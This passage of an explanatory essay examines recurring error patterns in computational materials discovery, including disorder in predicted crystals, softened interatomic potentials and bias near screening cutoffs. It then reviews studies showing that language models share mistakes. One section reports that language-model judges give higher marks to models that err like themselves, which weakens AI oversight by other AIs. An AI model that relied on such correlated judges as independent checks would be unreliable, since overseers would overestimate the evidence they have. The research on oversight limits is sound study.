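This share also depends heavily on which targets the group chose. Nine of the ten List A targets combine palladium with copper or gold, metals that mix easily. The rule for choosing List A may have selected for this problem, because if two of three elements dissolve in each other, chemists are less likely to have found a distinct compound of all three, and the system will look unexplored. List C, which the group had screened for disorder, had no disordered versions, but three of its eight targets still failed. A random sample from the databases could give a different mix of failures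 from any of the lists.

In most of the remaining failures, the sample separated into several phases, usually known compounds. According to the hull calculation, the target should have had a lower energy than any such mixture. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the database may lack a competing compound, the calculated energies may be wrong, or temperature and reaction speed may have determined the outcome.

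Some of these failures may share a cause. Three targets, GdFeGe₂, Gd₂Fe₃Ge₅ and GdFeGe₃, contain the same elements, and all three samples contained the known phase GdFe₀.₃₇Ge₂, in which iron fills only about a third of its sites. A database of ordered structures can represent such a phase only approximately, so the hull may have understated its stability. If so, these errors are also due to disorder, but in the competing compound rather than the target. The disorder classifier gave at least two of the targets a probability of disorder of about 1%, which may well be correct, since it assesses only the target and not its competitors.

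Nobody has tested this explanation, and the shared phase could have formed for some other reason. The phase was easy to notice only because the group happened to try three compounds of gadolinium, iron and germanium. A researcher who tried only one would have seen a single unexplained decomposition.

### Three tests that separate most successes from failures

After the experiments, Di Gianluca and colleagues looked for properties that could have predicted the outcomes. They found three:

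- The disorder probability is below 0.2.
- The compound lies below the OQMD hull, calculated from all other compositions in its system.
- At least one of the structures that a database places below the hull is dynamically stable.

A crystal is dynamically stable if every small displacement of its atoms raises its energy. If some displacement lowers the energy, the calculated frequency of that vibration is imaginary, and the atoms would move away from their predicted positions. The group calculated the vibrations with MatterSim, a machine-learned model of the forces between atoms, so none of the three tests requires new DFT calculations.

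Eleven targets pass all three tests, and eight of them formed. None of the other 23 targets formed. Applying the tests in order shows what each one contributes.

| Test | Additional failures it flags |
|---|---|
| Disorder probability | 17 |
| Position relative to the OQMD hull | 3 (NbNi₂B₂, GdFeGe₂, LaRuC₂) |
| Dynamic stability | 3 (LaNiSi₃, GdSn₆Co₄, GdFeGe₃) |
| None of the three | 3 (TiPt₅Ge, Ti₂Pt₈Si, Gd₂Fe₃Ge₅) |

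The disorder test accounts for most of the detected failures, but not all of the 17 it flags were disordered. Two separated into several phases and four were unidentified. For example, La₅Al₃Co₂ had a high disorder probability, but its sample consisted mainly of a known compound of the same elements in different proportions. The test can therefore flag a failure without identifying its cause, perhaps because formulas prone to mixing also tend to have competing phases.

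The table makes the hull test look better than it is. In OQMD, GdFeGe₂ is only 0.2 meV per atom above the hull and LaRuC₂ only 0.9, differences far smaller than the usual errors in such calculations. Both would pass if the limit were 1 meV per atom higher. The LaRuC₂ sample also seems to have oxidised, since it contained ruthenium metal and lanthanum hydroxide, so its failure is weak evidence against the prediction.

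The main weakness is that the tests work well on the same 34 compounds the group used to choose them. A random choice of 11 targets would include all eight that formed only about once in 110,000 tries, so the link between the tests and success is very unlikely to be pure chance, even if the group considered many other tests first. But eight out of 11 is a poor guide to how well the tests will work on other compounds. Treating the 11 as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 94% for the success rate, and allowing for how the tests were chosen would widen it. The group had already used the threshold of 0.2 for List C, so it did not choose that value entirely after the fact. Still, a threshold of 0.19 would have excluded one of the three new compounds, ZrPt₅Si, which has a disorder probability of 0.20 after rounding.

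The results also depend on the three samples that could be ordered or disordered. All three fail the disorder test. If they are ordered, the tests rejected three correct predictions and caught 20 of 23 failures.

### The three unexplained failures

TiPt₅Ge is the closest thing in the study to an idiosyncratic error. It was predicted to have the same structure as TiPt₅Si, which did form, with germanium in place of silicon. Germanium is directly below silicon in the periodic table, and both databases that list the compounds predict that TiPt₅Ge is slightly more stable relative to competing phases than TiPt₅Si is. A chemist who had seen TiPt₅Si form would have had good reason to expect TiPt₅Ge to form too, but the sample contained platinum and a platinum germanide, and the titanium must be in some phase that Di Gianluca and colleagues could not identify.

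Comparing databases would have raised doubts about Ti₂Pt₈Si. OQMD places it 4.8 meV per atom below the hull and Alexandria places it 90.4 meV per atom above, so at least one of them must be wrong. One can make this comparison without a theory about the kind of error involved. However, databases often disagree. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 are below the hull in one and above it in another. If the group had accepted only compounds below the hull in every database that lists them, it would have rejected ScCrC₂ and YCoSi, both of which formed.

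Comparing the two databases would not have helped with the other two compounds. OQMD and Alexandria agree about TiPt₅Ge, and only OQMD lists Gd₂Fe₃Ge₅. The sample from the attempt to make Gd₂Fe₃Ge₅ contained GdFe₀.₃₇Ge₂, in which the iron sites are only partly filled.

These failures may also not be final, because the group did not anneal any of the samples that separated into several phases. ZrPt₅Si made up only 29% of its sample after melting, but annealing for a week at 1,000 °C raised this to 97%. Without this annealing, the group might well have counted it as a failure. TiPt₅Ge and the other two could conceivably form under similar treatment, although their samples contained none of the predicted structures, whereas some ZrPt₅Si was present before annealing.

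### Why other groups had such different success rates

Groups that have tried to synthesise sets of predicted compounds have had results ranging from almost complete success to complete failure. Di Gianluca and colleagues summarise several of these attempts. In 2015, Gautier and colleagues reported that 15 of the 16 compounds they attempted, none of them previously reported, had formed in the predicted ordered structure. A year later, Narayan and colleagues reported trying 15 sulfides and selenides without making any. Prein and colleagues (2025) made 7 of 16 targets taken from databases, but six of the seven had reportedly been made before. The A-Lab's revised count of 36 out of 57 is a higher proportion than Prein and colleagues achieved, but it includes partly disordered versions of the targets.

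Gautier and colleagues studied 483 compositions from a single chemical family, each with one atom of each of three elements and a total of 18 valence electrons, the outer electrons involved in bonding. Of these, 400 were unreported. Chemists already had good intuitions about which compounds of this kind are stable. For each system, the group computed the energies of the known phases and of hypothetical ones modelled on related compounds. They could therefore compare each predicted compound with more relevant competing phases than a general-purpose database might provide.

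Their predictions also had much more room for error. The six products that formed as a single phase were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, compared with a median of about 25 for the eight compounds that formed in the later study. An error of 20 or 30 meV per atom in a calculated energy could easily overturn a typical prediction from the databases, but it would not change the predictions for these six. A large margin doesn't rule out disorder, because the hull contains no disordered phases, but most of the compounds also had a low disorder probability.

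They also provide a partial test of the disorder criterion on compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues did not make. Ten of the 15 that formed have a disorder probability below 0.2, so the criterion would have rejected the other five. The classifier may even have had an advantage, since its training data could have included compounds published in 2015. A researcher who uses the criterion to save effort might accept this loss, but a high disorder probability doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

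Narayan and colleagues chose systems with no known three-element compound, as Di Gianluca and colleagues did for List A, which also produced no successes. Such a system may have no known compound because nobody has looked, or because chemists looked, found nothing and did not publish. The second would be evidence against the prediction, but readers can't tell from the published record which is true. This is one reason why Di Gianluca and colleagues want groups to report failures as well as successes.

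Montoya and colleagues (2024) examined six oxide systems in which they had predicted new compounds. They found new compounds in one of the six, but not the ones they had predicted. The calculation had correctly suggested that the record for that system was incomplete.

These campaigns differ in chemistry, synthesis method and what they count as success, so no single success rate describes computational prediction. The difference between 15 of 16 and 0 of 15 is far too large to be luck. The most plausible explanation is that the first group made a narrower kind of prediction, with larger margins, in a family of compounds that chemists already understood.

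### The same fault in conventional databases

All ten targets that produced disordered versions have entries in OQMD, a database of DFT calculations on known and hypothetical crystals. Five of the ten came from List B, which drew only on OQMD. A conventional database can therefore contain the main fault that critics found in GNoME's list, even without a generative model.

The likely cause is that the hull compares only ordered cells at absolute zero, regardless of their source. If so, proposing better candidates will not remove the fault unless the generator also learns which ones would be disordered, or someone checks for disorder afterwards. The choice of generator may still affect how often the fault occurs, since the classifier flagged a much larger share of compounds from GNoME than from the Materials Project.

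According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, a more complete prediction would model each system at realistic temperatures and include the liquid, the disordered mixtures and the transitions between disorder and order. Materials scientists can already do this for individual systems with CALPHAD, a method that combines calculations with measured data, but not yet for every combination of elements.

### One mistake in nearly 384 experiments

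An organic chemistry project in autumn 2026 shows how a mistake in an experimental plan can recur hundreds of times without anyone noticing it in advance. Google and Molecule.one combined the language model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's system for planning and running chemistry experiments. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* lists their preprint, *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*, as joint work with Google DeepMind.

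The fullest news account, IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, dates the start of the project to 2 October. The researchers asked for a valuable new reaction that could take place in a single container. Within three days, the system proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule to join two common building blocks of drugs with a carbon–carbon bond. On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, each on two starting compounds. Human chemists then revised the plan, and two days later the robots began work.

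The experiments produced some promising intermediates, but the nitrogen stayed in place. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients used in nearly all 384 experiments reacted badly with each other. According to the preprint, as quoted by IT之家, neither the human researchers nor the AI system had noticed this beforehand. One of the planned experiments did not use this pair, and it worked.

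The error was highly patterned, since almost every experiment in the plan shared the same feature. This did not help the chemists who reviewed the plan, because they did not recognise the feature as a problem. Reading 300 of the experiments would have told them no more about it than reading one. The system and its reviewers had made the same oversight.

Because the robots had repeated the experiment, the nearly complete failure was obvious, and the lone success showed that the basic idea could work. The chemists still had to analyse the products to find the cause of the failures. They and the AI system then replaced the problem ingredient and changed other conditions. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded, as did six of seven in the final round.

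Using several different ingredients in that role, instead of repeating one, would have wasted fewer of the 384 experiments and made the bad combination easier to identify. This is a reason to vary an experimental plan even when nobody suspects a particular fault.

This is a single case, reported by the companies that ran the project. It doesn't show how often experts miss such problems, or whether these chemists should have seen this one. Independent test results give some reason to expect language models to struggle with this sort of decision. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of tests from the chemistry company onepot AI, includes questions about whether a reaction will work under specified conditions and which catalyst will work better. Its results show a clear gap between models' general competence in chemistry and their ability to make real experimental decisions.

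For solid materials, a group using the A-Lab has begun recording how ingredients react in pairs. *The Precursor Genome* (2026) reports reactions between every possible pair of 46 common ingredients, 1,035 in all. The dataset includes the full range of outcomes, with raw diffraction patterns and expert-validated refinements. Anyone who doubts an identification can refit the original data, whereas the A-Lab's critics had to trace theirs from published plots. A planner could also look up a pair before using it. However, a table of pairs can't show problems that appear only when three or more ingredients are present, and it would not have covered the organic compounds in the Google project.

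## What happens to known error patterns when materials models improve

Developers can change a generator to avoid a fault once someone has described it. The argument about expert checking assumes that they will do this for every recurrent fault and that the remaining errors will have nothing in common. Newer crystal generators and newer models of the forces between atoms allow a partial test of both assumptions.

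### Building symmetry into the generator

Song and Cheng took 500 structures from each of seven public crystal generators and applied their plausibility rules before relaxation. They did the same for MP-20, a standard benchmark of Materials Project crystals with up to 20 atoms per cell. Nearly all the structures passed a check that only rejects those with atoms less than 0.7 ångströms apart. The strictest rule set split the generators into two groups.

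| Source of the structures | Share passing the strictest rules |
|---|---|
| Generators that place atoms freely | 0–2.5% |
| Generators with symmetry built in | 29.9–46.1% |
| MP-20 | 64.3% |

These figures cover only structures to which the program could assign ionic charges.

A generator of the first kind chooses coordinates for every atom separately. In most real crystals, symmetry makes many of the atoms equivalent, but a little scatter in the generated coordinates makes every site look different, which breaks the rule on distinct sites (Law 7). Generators of the second kind work with Wyckoff positions, the sets of equivalent sites that each space group allows. The model picks a position and an element, and the symmetry operations place the other atoms in their exact positions.

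Some of the failures come only from imprecise atom positions. Song and Cheng relaxed 260 candidates from MatterGen, which places atoms freely, and the number that satisfied the rule on distinct sites rose from 61 to 113. Relaxation removed about a quarter of the failures and left 147. Across the seven generators, the same rule accounted for much of the gap even after relaxation.

This is good evidence that developers can eliminate an error pattern, but the improvement came from a change in design rather than from general progress. Among the generators that place atoms freely, from DiffCSP (2023) to MiAD (2025), none passed more than 2.5% of the time.

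The MP-20 benchmark also limits how well a generator can do by imitating it. A generator that reproduced MP-20 perfectly would still fail the rules more than a third of the time, whereas measured crystals passed about 82% of the time in Song and Cheng's main test. Much of the difference probably comes from computed crystals that nobody has made. Only 43–66% of the unrecorded Materials Project entries satisfied the rule on distinct sites, a much lower share than among recorded crystals. A generator that learns from such entries will also learn their tendency to break the rules.

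Built-in symmetry also doesn't answer the chemists' original question, because the generator still puts a single element on each Wyckoff position. It could propose ordered Mg₃NiO₄, which is highly symmetric and passes the rule on distinct sites, even though the metals mix in the real oxide. Low symmetry revealed the fault in GNoME's list as a whole. If symmetric generators still order metals that should mix, some of the fault will remain, but low symmetry will no longer reveal it. The comparison of seven generators doesn't measure how often this happens.

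### Generators that can represent disorder

A more direct remedy is to let the generator put two elements on one site. *Dis-GEN* (Petersen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a crystal as a table with one column for each Wyckoff position. Each column records what fraction of the position each element fills, so a position can be 70% zirconium and 30% hafnium, or partly empty. A neural network learns to compress each table into a short list of numbers and rebuild the table from that list. Sampling new lists then produces new crystals. The group used 138,692 measured structures from the ICSD, of which 72,855 had at least one partly filled or shared position.

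The network rebuilds crystals well. It recognised which positions were disordered 99.8% of the time, and its occupancies were off by 0.06 on average. However, the data included duplicate ICSD entries and were split at random, so some test crystals may also have been in the training set. The quality of the new crystals is harder to judge. Of those that passed a first symmetry filter, 96% had no atoms too close together, but only 55% passed a test of charge balance. Real crystals from the test set passed at the same rate, because the test assumes one likely charge for each element. The test therefore can't show whether the generated compositions are worse than real ones.

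Petersen and colleagues show four generated crystals and say that one, Na₇.₉₂Mg₈H₃.₇₆F₁₀.₈₈, looks chemically unreasonable. At their usual charges, its sodium and magnesium supply about 24 positive charges, while its hydrogen and fluorine could supply at most 15 negative ones. Petersen and colleagues also generated oxides of zinc and vanadium, and found both the ordered and the disordered candidates unstable. The hull ignores entropy, so it may slightly understate the stability of the disordered ones. The group suggests that the problem is general, because nothing in the model steers it towards stable structures. They also note that its outputs tend to resemble battery electrodes and alloys, which are among the most studied disordered materials.

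*DMFlow* (Wu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each site a list of probabilities, one per element, and keeps their sum at one throughout generation. Letting the probabilities drift and rescaling them afterwards lowered the share of small-cell compositions that passed a charge-balance test from 69% to 30% with one rescaling method and 23% with another. As with built-in symmetry, a better representation made a common error less frequent.

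Wu and colleagues tested the model on two tasks. In the first, they supplied the elements on each site and had the model predict the geometry. It matched 71% of known disordered crystals with up to 20 atoms per cell, and 49% of a set with up to 50. This task measures how well the model arranges the sites, but not whether it can predict which elements mix, because the input already specifies that.

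The second task was to generate crystals from scratch. About 88% of the small ones had no clashing atoms, but the number of elements per crystal did not follow the real distribution. Matching it would require changing that number by an average of roughly 0.7 for small cells and 1.6 for larger ones. Unrelated errors in both directions would tend to cancel out in this comparison, so at least part of the error is systematic.

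None of these scores measures whether elements that share a site in the generated crystal would also share it when the material is made. Peng and Zhong also treat it as an open question whether such models reproduce the right statistics of disorder. Nobody appears to have sorted either generator's remaining errors by type, so there is no direct evidence that those errors are scattered.

Improved models may produce new error patterns. DMFlow has to turn its probabilities into definite lists of elements. It classifies a site as ordered if the probability of the most likely element exceeds that of the second by a set threshold, and otherwise decides by a vote among five simple rules. If the threshold were too high, the model would repeatedly mix elements that are actually ordered, the reverse of GNoME's mistake. Chemists could spot this as easily as they spotted GNoME's mistake.

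Adding a check for disorder doesn't guarantee success either. According to Peng and Zhong, MatterGen's workflow already included a step to match ordered structures with disordered ones when assessing novelty. Its showcase compound, TaCr₂O₆, still seems to have been a known disordered phase.

### An error that came from the training data

The best-measured error pattern in materials models concerns forces, not disorder. Machine-learned interatomic potentials, such as MatterSim, predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them much faster than DFT does. A universal potential does this for nearly any combination of elements. If the energy is pictured as a landscape, a stable crystal lies at the bottom of a valley. The steeper the valley's sides, the more strongly the atoms are pulled back when they move.

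*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested three early universal potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. All three made the valleys in the potential energy surface too shallow. They underestimated the energies of most surfaces and crystal defects, and most of the barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through a crystal. In over 90% of 229 compounds, the highest vibration frequency came out too low.

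To separate this pattern from random error, the group plotted each model's forces against the DFT forces for the same atoms. The points scatter around a line with a slope of 1 if the model makes only random errors, and the slope is lower if it systematically underestimates forces. The group simulated 1,000 compounds from outside the training data, each at 1,000 K to push the atoms away from their resting positions. For all three models, more than 90% of the compounds had a slope below 1.

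The three networks have different designs, but all were trained mainly on Materials Project calculations in which atoms settle into their stable positions. These data contain many structures near the energy minimum and few at higher energies. The error therefore followed a pattern across compounds and was shared by all three models, so comparing the models would not have exposed it.

It also affects disorder. For mixtures of calcium oxide and magnesium oxide, all three potentials predicted a lower mixing energy than DFT did. Anyone who used them to calculate a phase diagram would have overestimated how much of one oxide dissolves in the other.

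An error this regular is easy to correct. If a model's forces in some material are all 20% too weak, a single DFT calculation is enough to show that they need to be multiplied by 1.25. If the errors were scattered, one correct value would be little help in correcting the others. Deng and colleagues found that adding one data point removed much of the softening.

The later Open Materials 2024 dataset (OMat24) addresses the cause of the softening by including many structures far from equilibrium. Peng and Zhong judge that training on such data can largely resolve the problem. *VibroML* (2026), a toolkit for calculating vibrations, adopted potentials trained on OMat24 for this reason. The accuracy of these potentials still depends on the DFT method used to produce the training data.

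*Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) compared models on the energy needed to split a crystal along a plane, using 36,718 DFT calculations on metallic compounds. Potentials trained on OMat24 were off by less than 6% on average and identified the most stable surface 87% of the time, without specific training on surfaces. Training data mattered more than the sophistication of the network, so enlarging a network without changing its data may leave its error pattern in place.

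### When a model collects its own evidence

A biased model can also pass on its bias. In *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, Wong and Yang (2026) adapted a model related to MACE-MP-0 to a liquid of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved cobalt and lithium. The model had been trained on solid crystals, so the liquid was unlike its training data. They collected up to 50 snapshots of the liquid from simulations, computed reference energies and forces with DFT, and retrained the model on them.

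They did this in two ways. In the first, the original model ran all five simulations. In the second, they retrained the model after each simulation and used the improved version for the next. The amount of data and the total simulated time were the same in both.

With the first method, the energy error on 22 independent structures was about 10 meV per atom after both 10 and 50 snapshots. With the second method, it fell from 10 to 6 meV per atom. In simulations, the models from the first method also produced chemical reactions that should not occur. The original model's simulations had reached only arrangements it predicted to be favourable, so its snapshots left out many of the arrangements that would have exposed its errors.

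The model's errors also shrank by about two thirds without becoming noticeably more scattered, at least in this one liquid. In its own simulations, the original model's energies were about 16 meV per atom too low on average. After several rounds of the second method, they were about 5 meV per atom too low. The typical size of an error was also 4 to 5 meV per atom, so nearly all of the remaining error was still in the same direction.

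GNoME's training loop similarly left out disordered crystals. More rounds could make its energy predictions for ordered structures more accurate without producing any evidence that a structure would not order. Peng and Zhong point out more generally that a conventional potential evaluates the arrangement of elements it is given, but doesn't determine which arrangements matter at a given temperature.

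### Why the best scores attract errors

Developers usually keep the candidates with the best scores rather than a random sample of a model's predictions. A candidate can score well because it is good or because an error in the model improved its score.

Suppose a model screens 100,000 candidates. Of these, 1,000 are stable, at 20 meV per atom below the hull, and the other 99,000 are unstable, at 40 meV per atom above it. Each prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 meV per atom. In addition, 1,000 of the unstable candidates belong to a chemical family whose energies the model systematically underestimates by 60 meV per atom. The developer accepts every candidate with a predicted energy below the hull.

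An ordinary unstable candidate passes only if its random error is below −40, which happens 2.3% of the time. Before random error is added, a member of the family has a predicted energy of −20, the same as a truly stable compound, so 84% of each pass. The table shows what happens if the developer halves the random error, corrects the family, or does both.

| Model | Stable compounds accepted | Wrong because of random error | Wrong because of the family's bias | Share of accepted list that is wrong |
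|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 841 | 2,230 | 841 | 78% |
| Random error halved | 977 | 3 | 977 | 50% |
| Family corrected | 841 | 2,252 | 0 | 73% |
| Both | 977 | 3 | 0 | 0.3% |

The original model's errors average zero across all the ordinary unstable candidates, but about −47 meV per atom among the 2,230 that it wrongly accepts. A developer who measured the model's accuracy on a random test set would therefore greatly overestimate how reliable the accepted list is.

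Halving the random error improves the list and makes its errors more alike. The family's share of the wrong entries rises from 27% to 99.7%, because large random errors become very rare while the bias does not change. This is the opposite of what the argument about expert checking implies. In the third row, the errors are scattered, as the argument implies, but they are so common that two random checks would have a 93% chance of finding one. The errors are both scattered and hard to find only in the last row, where the list is almost entirely correct and thirty random checks would have a 9% chance of finding one.

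The numbers are invented, and a different mix of errors would give different results. But real screening often resembles the second row, because developers can usually measure and reduce a model's error against DFT more easily than they can notice what DFT leaves out.

Song and Cheng's search for very stiff crystals shows how much a small bias matters near a cutoff. MatterGen produced 1,081 distinct candidates meant to have a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 400 gigapascals. UMA, one of the newer universal potentials, put 140 of them at or above that value. When the group computed 260 of the candidates with DFT, only one reached it. The DFT values were typically just 6% lower than UMA's, but that was enough to put almost every candidate below the target. UMA overestimated stiffness here, whereas the early potentials underestimated it. This could be a new bias or a result of looking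 at candidates chosen to be stiff, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

### Fewer errors, new patterns or scattered errors

When a model improves, it may make fewer errors of the same kinds, it may lose one common kind but keep or gain another, or its remaining errors may have nothing in common. Only the third outcome would make pattern-based checks useless. The evidence for the three outcomes is very uneven.

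Researchers have measured the fall in errors many times. *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Real-Time Analysis* (2025) compared twelve potentials' predictions of crystal vibrations with DFT and found that the latest potentials outperformed the leaders of an earlier benchmark. *MatRIS* (2026) reports a similar gain on about 10,000 structures as its training data grew. The improvement was particularly large for the highest vibration frequency, one of the quantities that softening had distorted. These studies mostly report average errors, which don't show whether the remaining errors are alike.

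Several common errors remain or become visible once a larger one is gone. *ILMlip* (2026), which introduces a family of fast potentials trained on OMat24, traces part of the potentials' error for molten salts to the DFT data. Those calculations omit dispersion, a weak attraction between atoms, and are known to considerably underestimate the density of molten alkali halides. Any potential that learns accurately from the same data should repeat this error. In the same work, the smaller models lose accuracy mainly on quantities that depend on the curvature of the energy landscape. Peng and Zhong describe another possible example, in which universal potentials can wrongly rank arrangements in compounds where one metal carries two different charges. A chemist could recognise each of these groups of cases from the formula or the type of calculation.

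Nobody seems to have measured the third outcome in materials models. To test it directly, researchers could check random samples from an older and a newer generator, have chemists sort the failures by type without knowing which generator produced them, and compare how often the same type recurs. This would be expensive for a good generator, because its failures are rare and finding each one would take many checks.

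For potentials, an easier test already exists. Deng and colleagues also calculated how much force error would remain if the slope were corrected to 1. Researchers could do the same for newer models and see whether the correction removes a smaller share of the error. A low share would show only that this pattern had gone, because the scatter around the line could still contain others. To find those, researchers would have to group the remaining errors by element, charge or structure.

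The laboratory results can't show whether isolated errors become a larger share as models improve. TiPt₅Ge, which Di Gianluca and colleagues failed to make, looks like one such error, but their targets came from several databases and selection rules, not from an older and a newer version of one system.

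## Whether language models' errors become more alike or more scattered

Sorting a crystal generator's mistakes by type is slow, because confirming each one takes a chemist's review or a furnace experiment. Language models are easier to study, because researchers can test them on thousands of questions with known answers. They have also begun to do some materials research. A system built on Gemini 4 Argon proposed the reaction that Molecule.one's robots tried, and language-model agents wrote the plausibility rules that Song and Cheng applied to GNoME.

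The published measurements of language models' errors seem to disagree, but the groups compared different things. One group found that errors became less consistent on harder problems, while two others found that better models made more similar mistakes. None of the three tested whether a model's mistakes on different questions share a feature.

### One model answering the same question many times

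A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answer to a question can change from one run to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average:

error = bias² + variance.

Incoherence is the variance in a model's answers, totaled over a set of questions, divided by the total error. If it is 0, the model repeats the same mistakes every time. If it is 1, the model's average answer is right and all of the error is scatter.

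Suppose a multiple-choice question has one tempting wrong option, which the model picks with probability q, and the model is otherwise right. Write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1). The average answer is then (1 − q, q). Its squared distance from the right answer, the bias term, is 2q². The average squared distance of the individual answers from their own average, the variance, is 2q(1 − q). The two add up to 2q, so the incoherence is 1 − q. A model that always picks the wrong option scores 0, and one that picks it a tenth of the time scores 0.9. High incoherence can therefore describe a model that usually gets the question right. (The group's main results use a different measure of distance between probabilities, but they found similar behaviour with this one.)

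The definition needs a correct answer to compare a model's answers with. If the answer key is wrong and a model gives the true answer every time, the calculation counts this as pure bias. Hägele and colleagues could measure only the scatter for open-ended safety questions, which have no single right answer.

Their other tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench). They scored each repair by the tests that the repaired program passed. They collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

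In every setting, incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the group split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were much more incoherent than the shorter ones but about as accurate. Yet giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved its accuracy, and slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that a model is struggling, not just a cause of inconsistent answers.

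Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as model size increased, but on the hardest questions they became less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every difficulty group, while variance fell much more slowly in the hardest group. Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

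The group also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias again fell faster than variance as the networks grew. Each network started each step from where its previous one had ended, and random errors usually accumulate over such a sequence unless something corrects them. One correction is to average several independent answers, which divides the variance by the number of answers but leaves the bias unchanged.

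These results suggest that a capable model working on a long, difficult task may make a different mistake each time it tries. They don't show whether its mistakes on different tasks will look alike.

### Two models that are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took every pair of models on two public leaderboards, found the questions both answered wrongly, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

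| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

The chance rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options instead of four.

More accurate models agreed more often. According to the group's regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure is 74% for two models one standard deviation above average and 52% for two models one standard deviation below. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

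This rate ignores questions that only one of the models got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that includes every question. The difficulty is that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes will still agree at least 81% of the time. The group's measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

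CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and they will give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they instead fail on the same fifth of the questions and choose the same wrong option on half of those, they agree on 90% of all questions, and CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.71. If they fail on the same questions but always choose different wrong options, CAPA is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near tie.

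Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains much of the trend, but they have not established the cause.

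They also found that language models give higher marks to models that make mistakes like their own. Judging without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which can be scored exactly. It got 51% right, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. The link between similarity and marks held for all nine judges after they adjusted for accuracy.

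### Later measurements

Both studies used models that are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) included newer ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which tested how well language models pick the better of two responses to a prompt. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. By their formula, the three leading models together provide about as much evidence as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4, independent judges.

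Some of that correlation could come from mistakes in the reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, every judge that chooses the better response appears to make the same error. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and three judges with 92% measured accuracy otherwise made unrelated mistakes, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the reference answers at random and found little effect, but they report this for the weaker judges, which make many more errors of their own. On a second set of pairs, where the leading three judges were right only 71% of the time, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, but the errors of three Gemini models were hardly more correlated than those of the open-weight models.

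Other recent tests also find that models share many errors:

- On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.
- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in a group of leading ones were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or about 3%. That was far more than a standard calculation from the correlation between pairs had predicted.
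- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 cited for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes most reasonable forecasts wrong in the same direction.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave 15 small models questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Much of each model's error therefore recurred when the researchers asked again, and a good part of it also appeared in other models. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflate such correlations. With methods less sensitive to those questions, the correlation between different models' average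 errors fell from 0.83 to about 0.65.

The evidence that language models share errors is therefore strong, and at least one test on current models supports the trend linking shared errors to accuracy. But shared errors don't necessarily follow a pattern. The 16 questions that all 15 models got wrong might have a common theme or nothing in common, and the count alone can't show which.

### Whether mistakes gather in recognisable places

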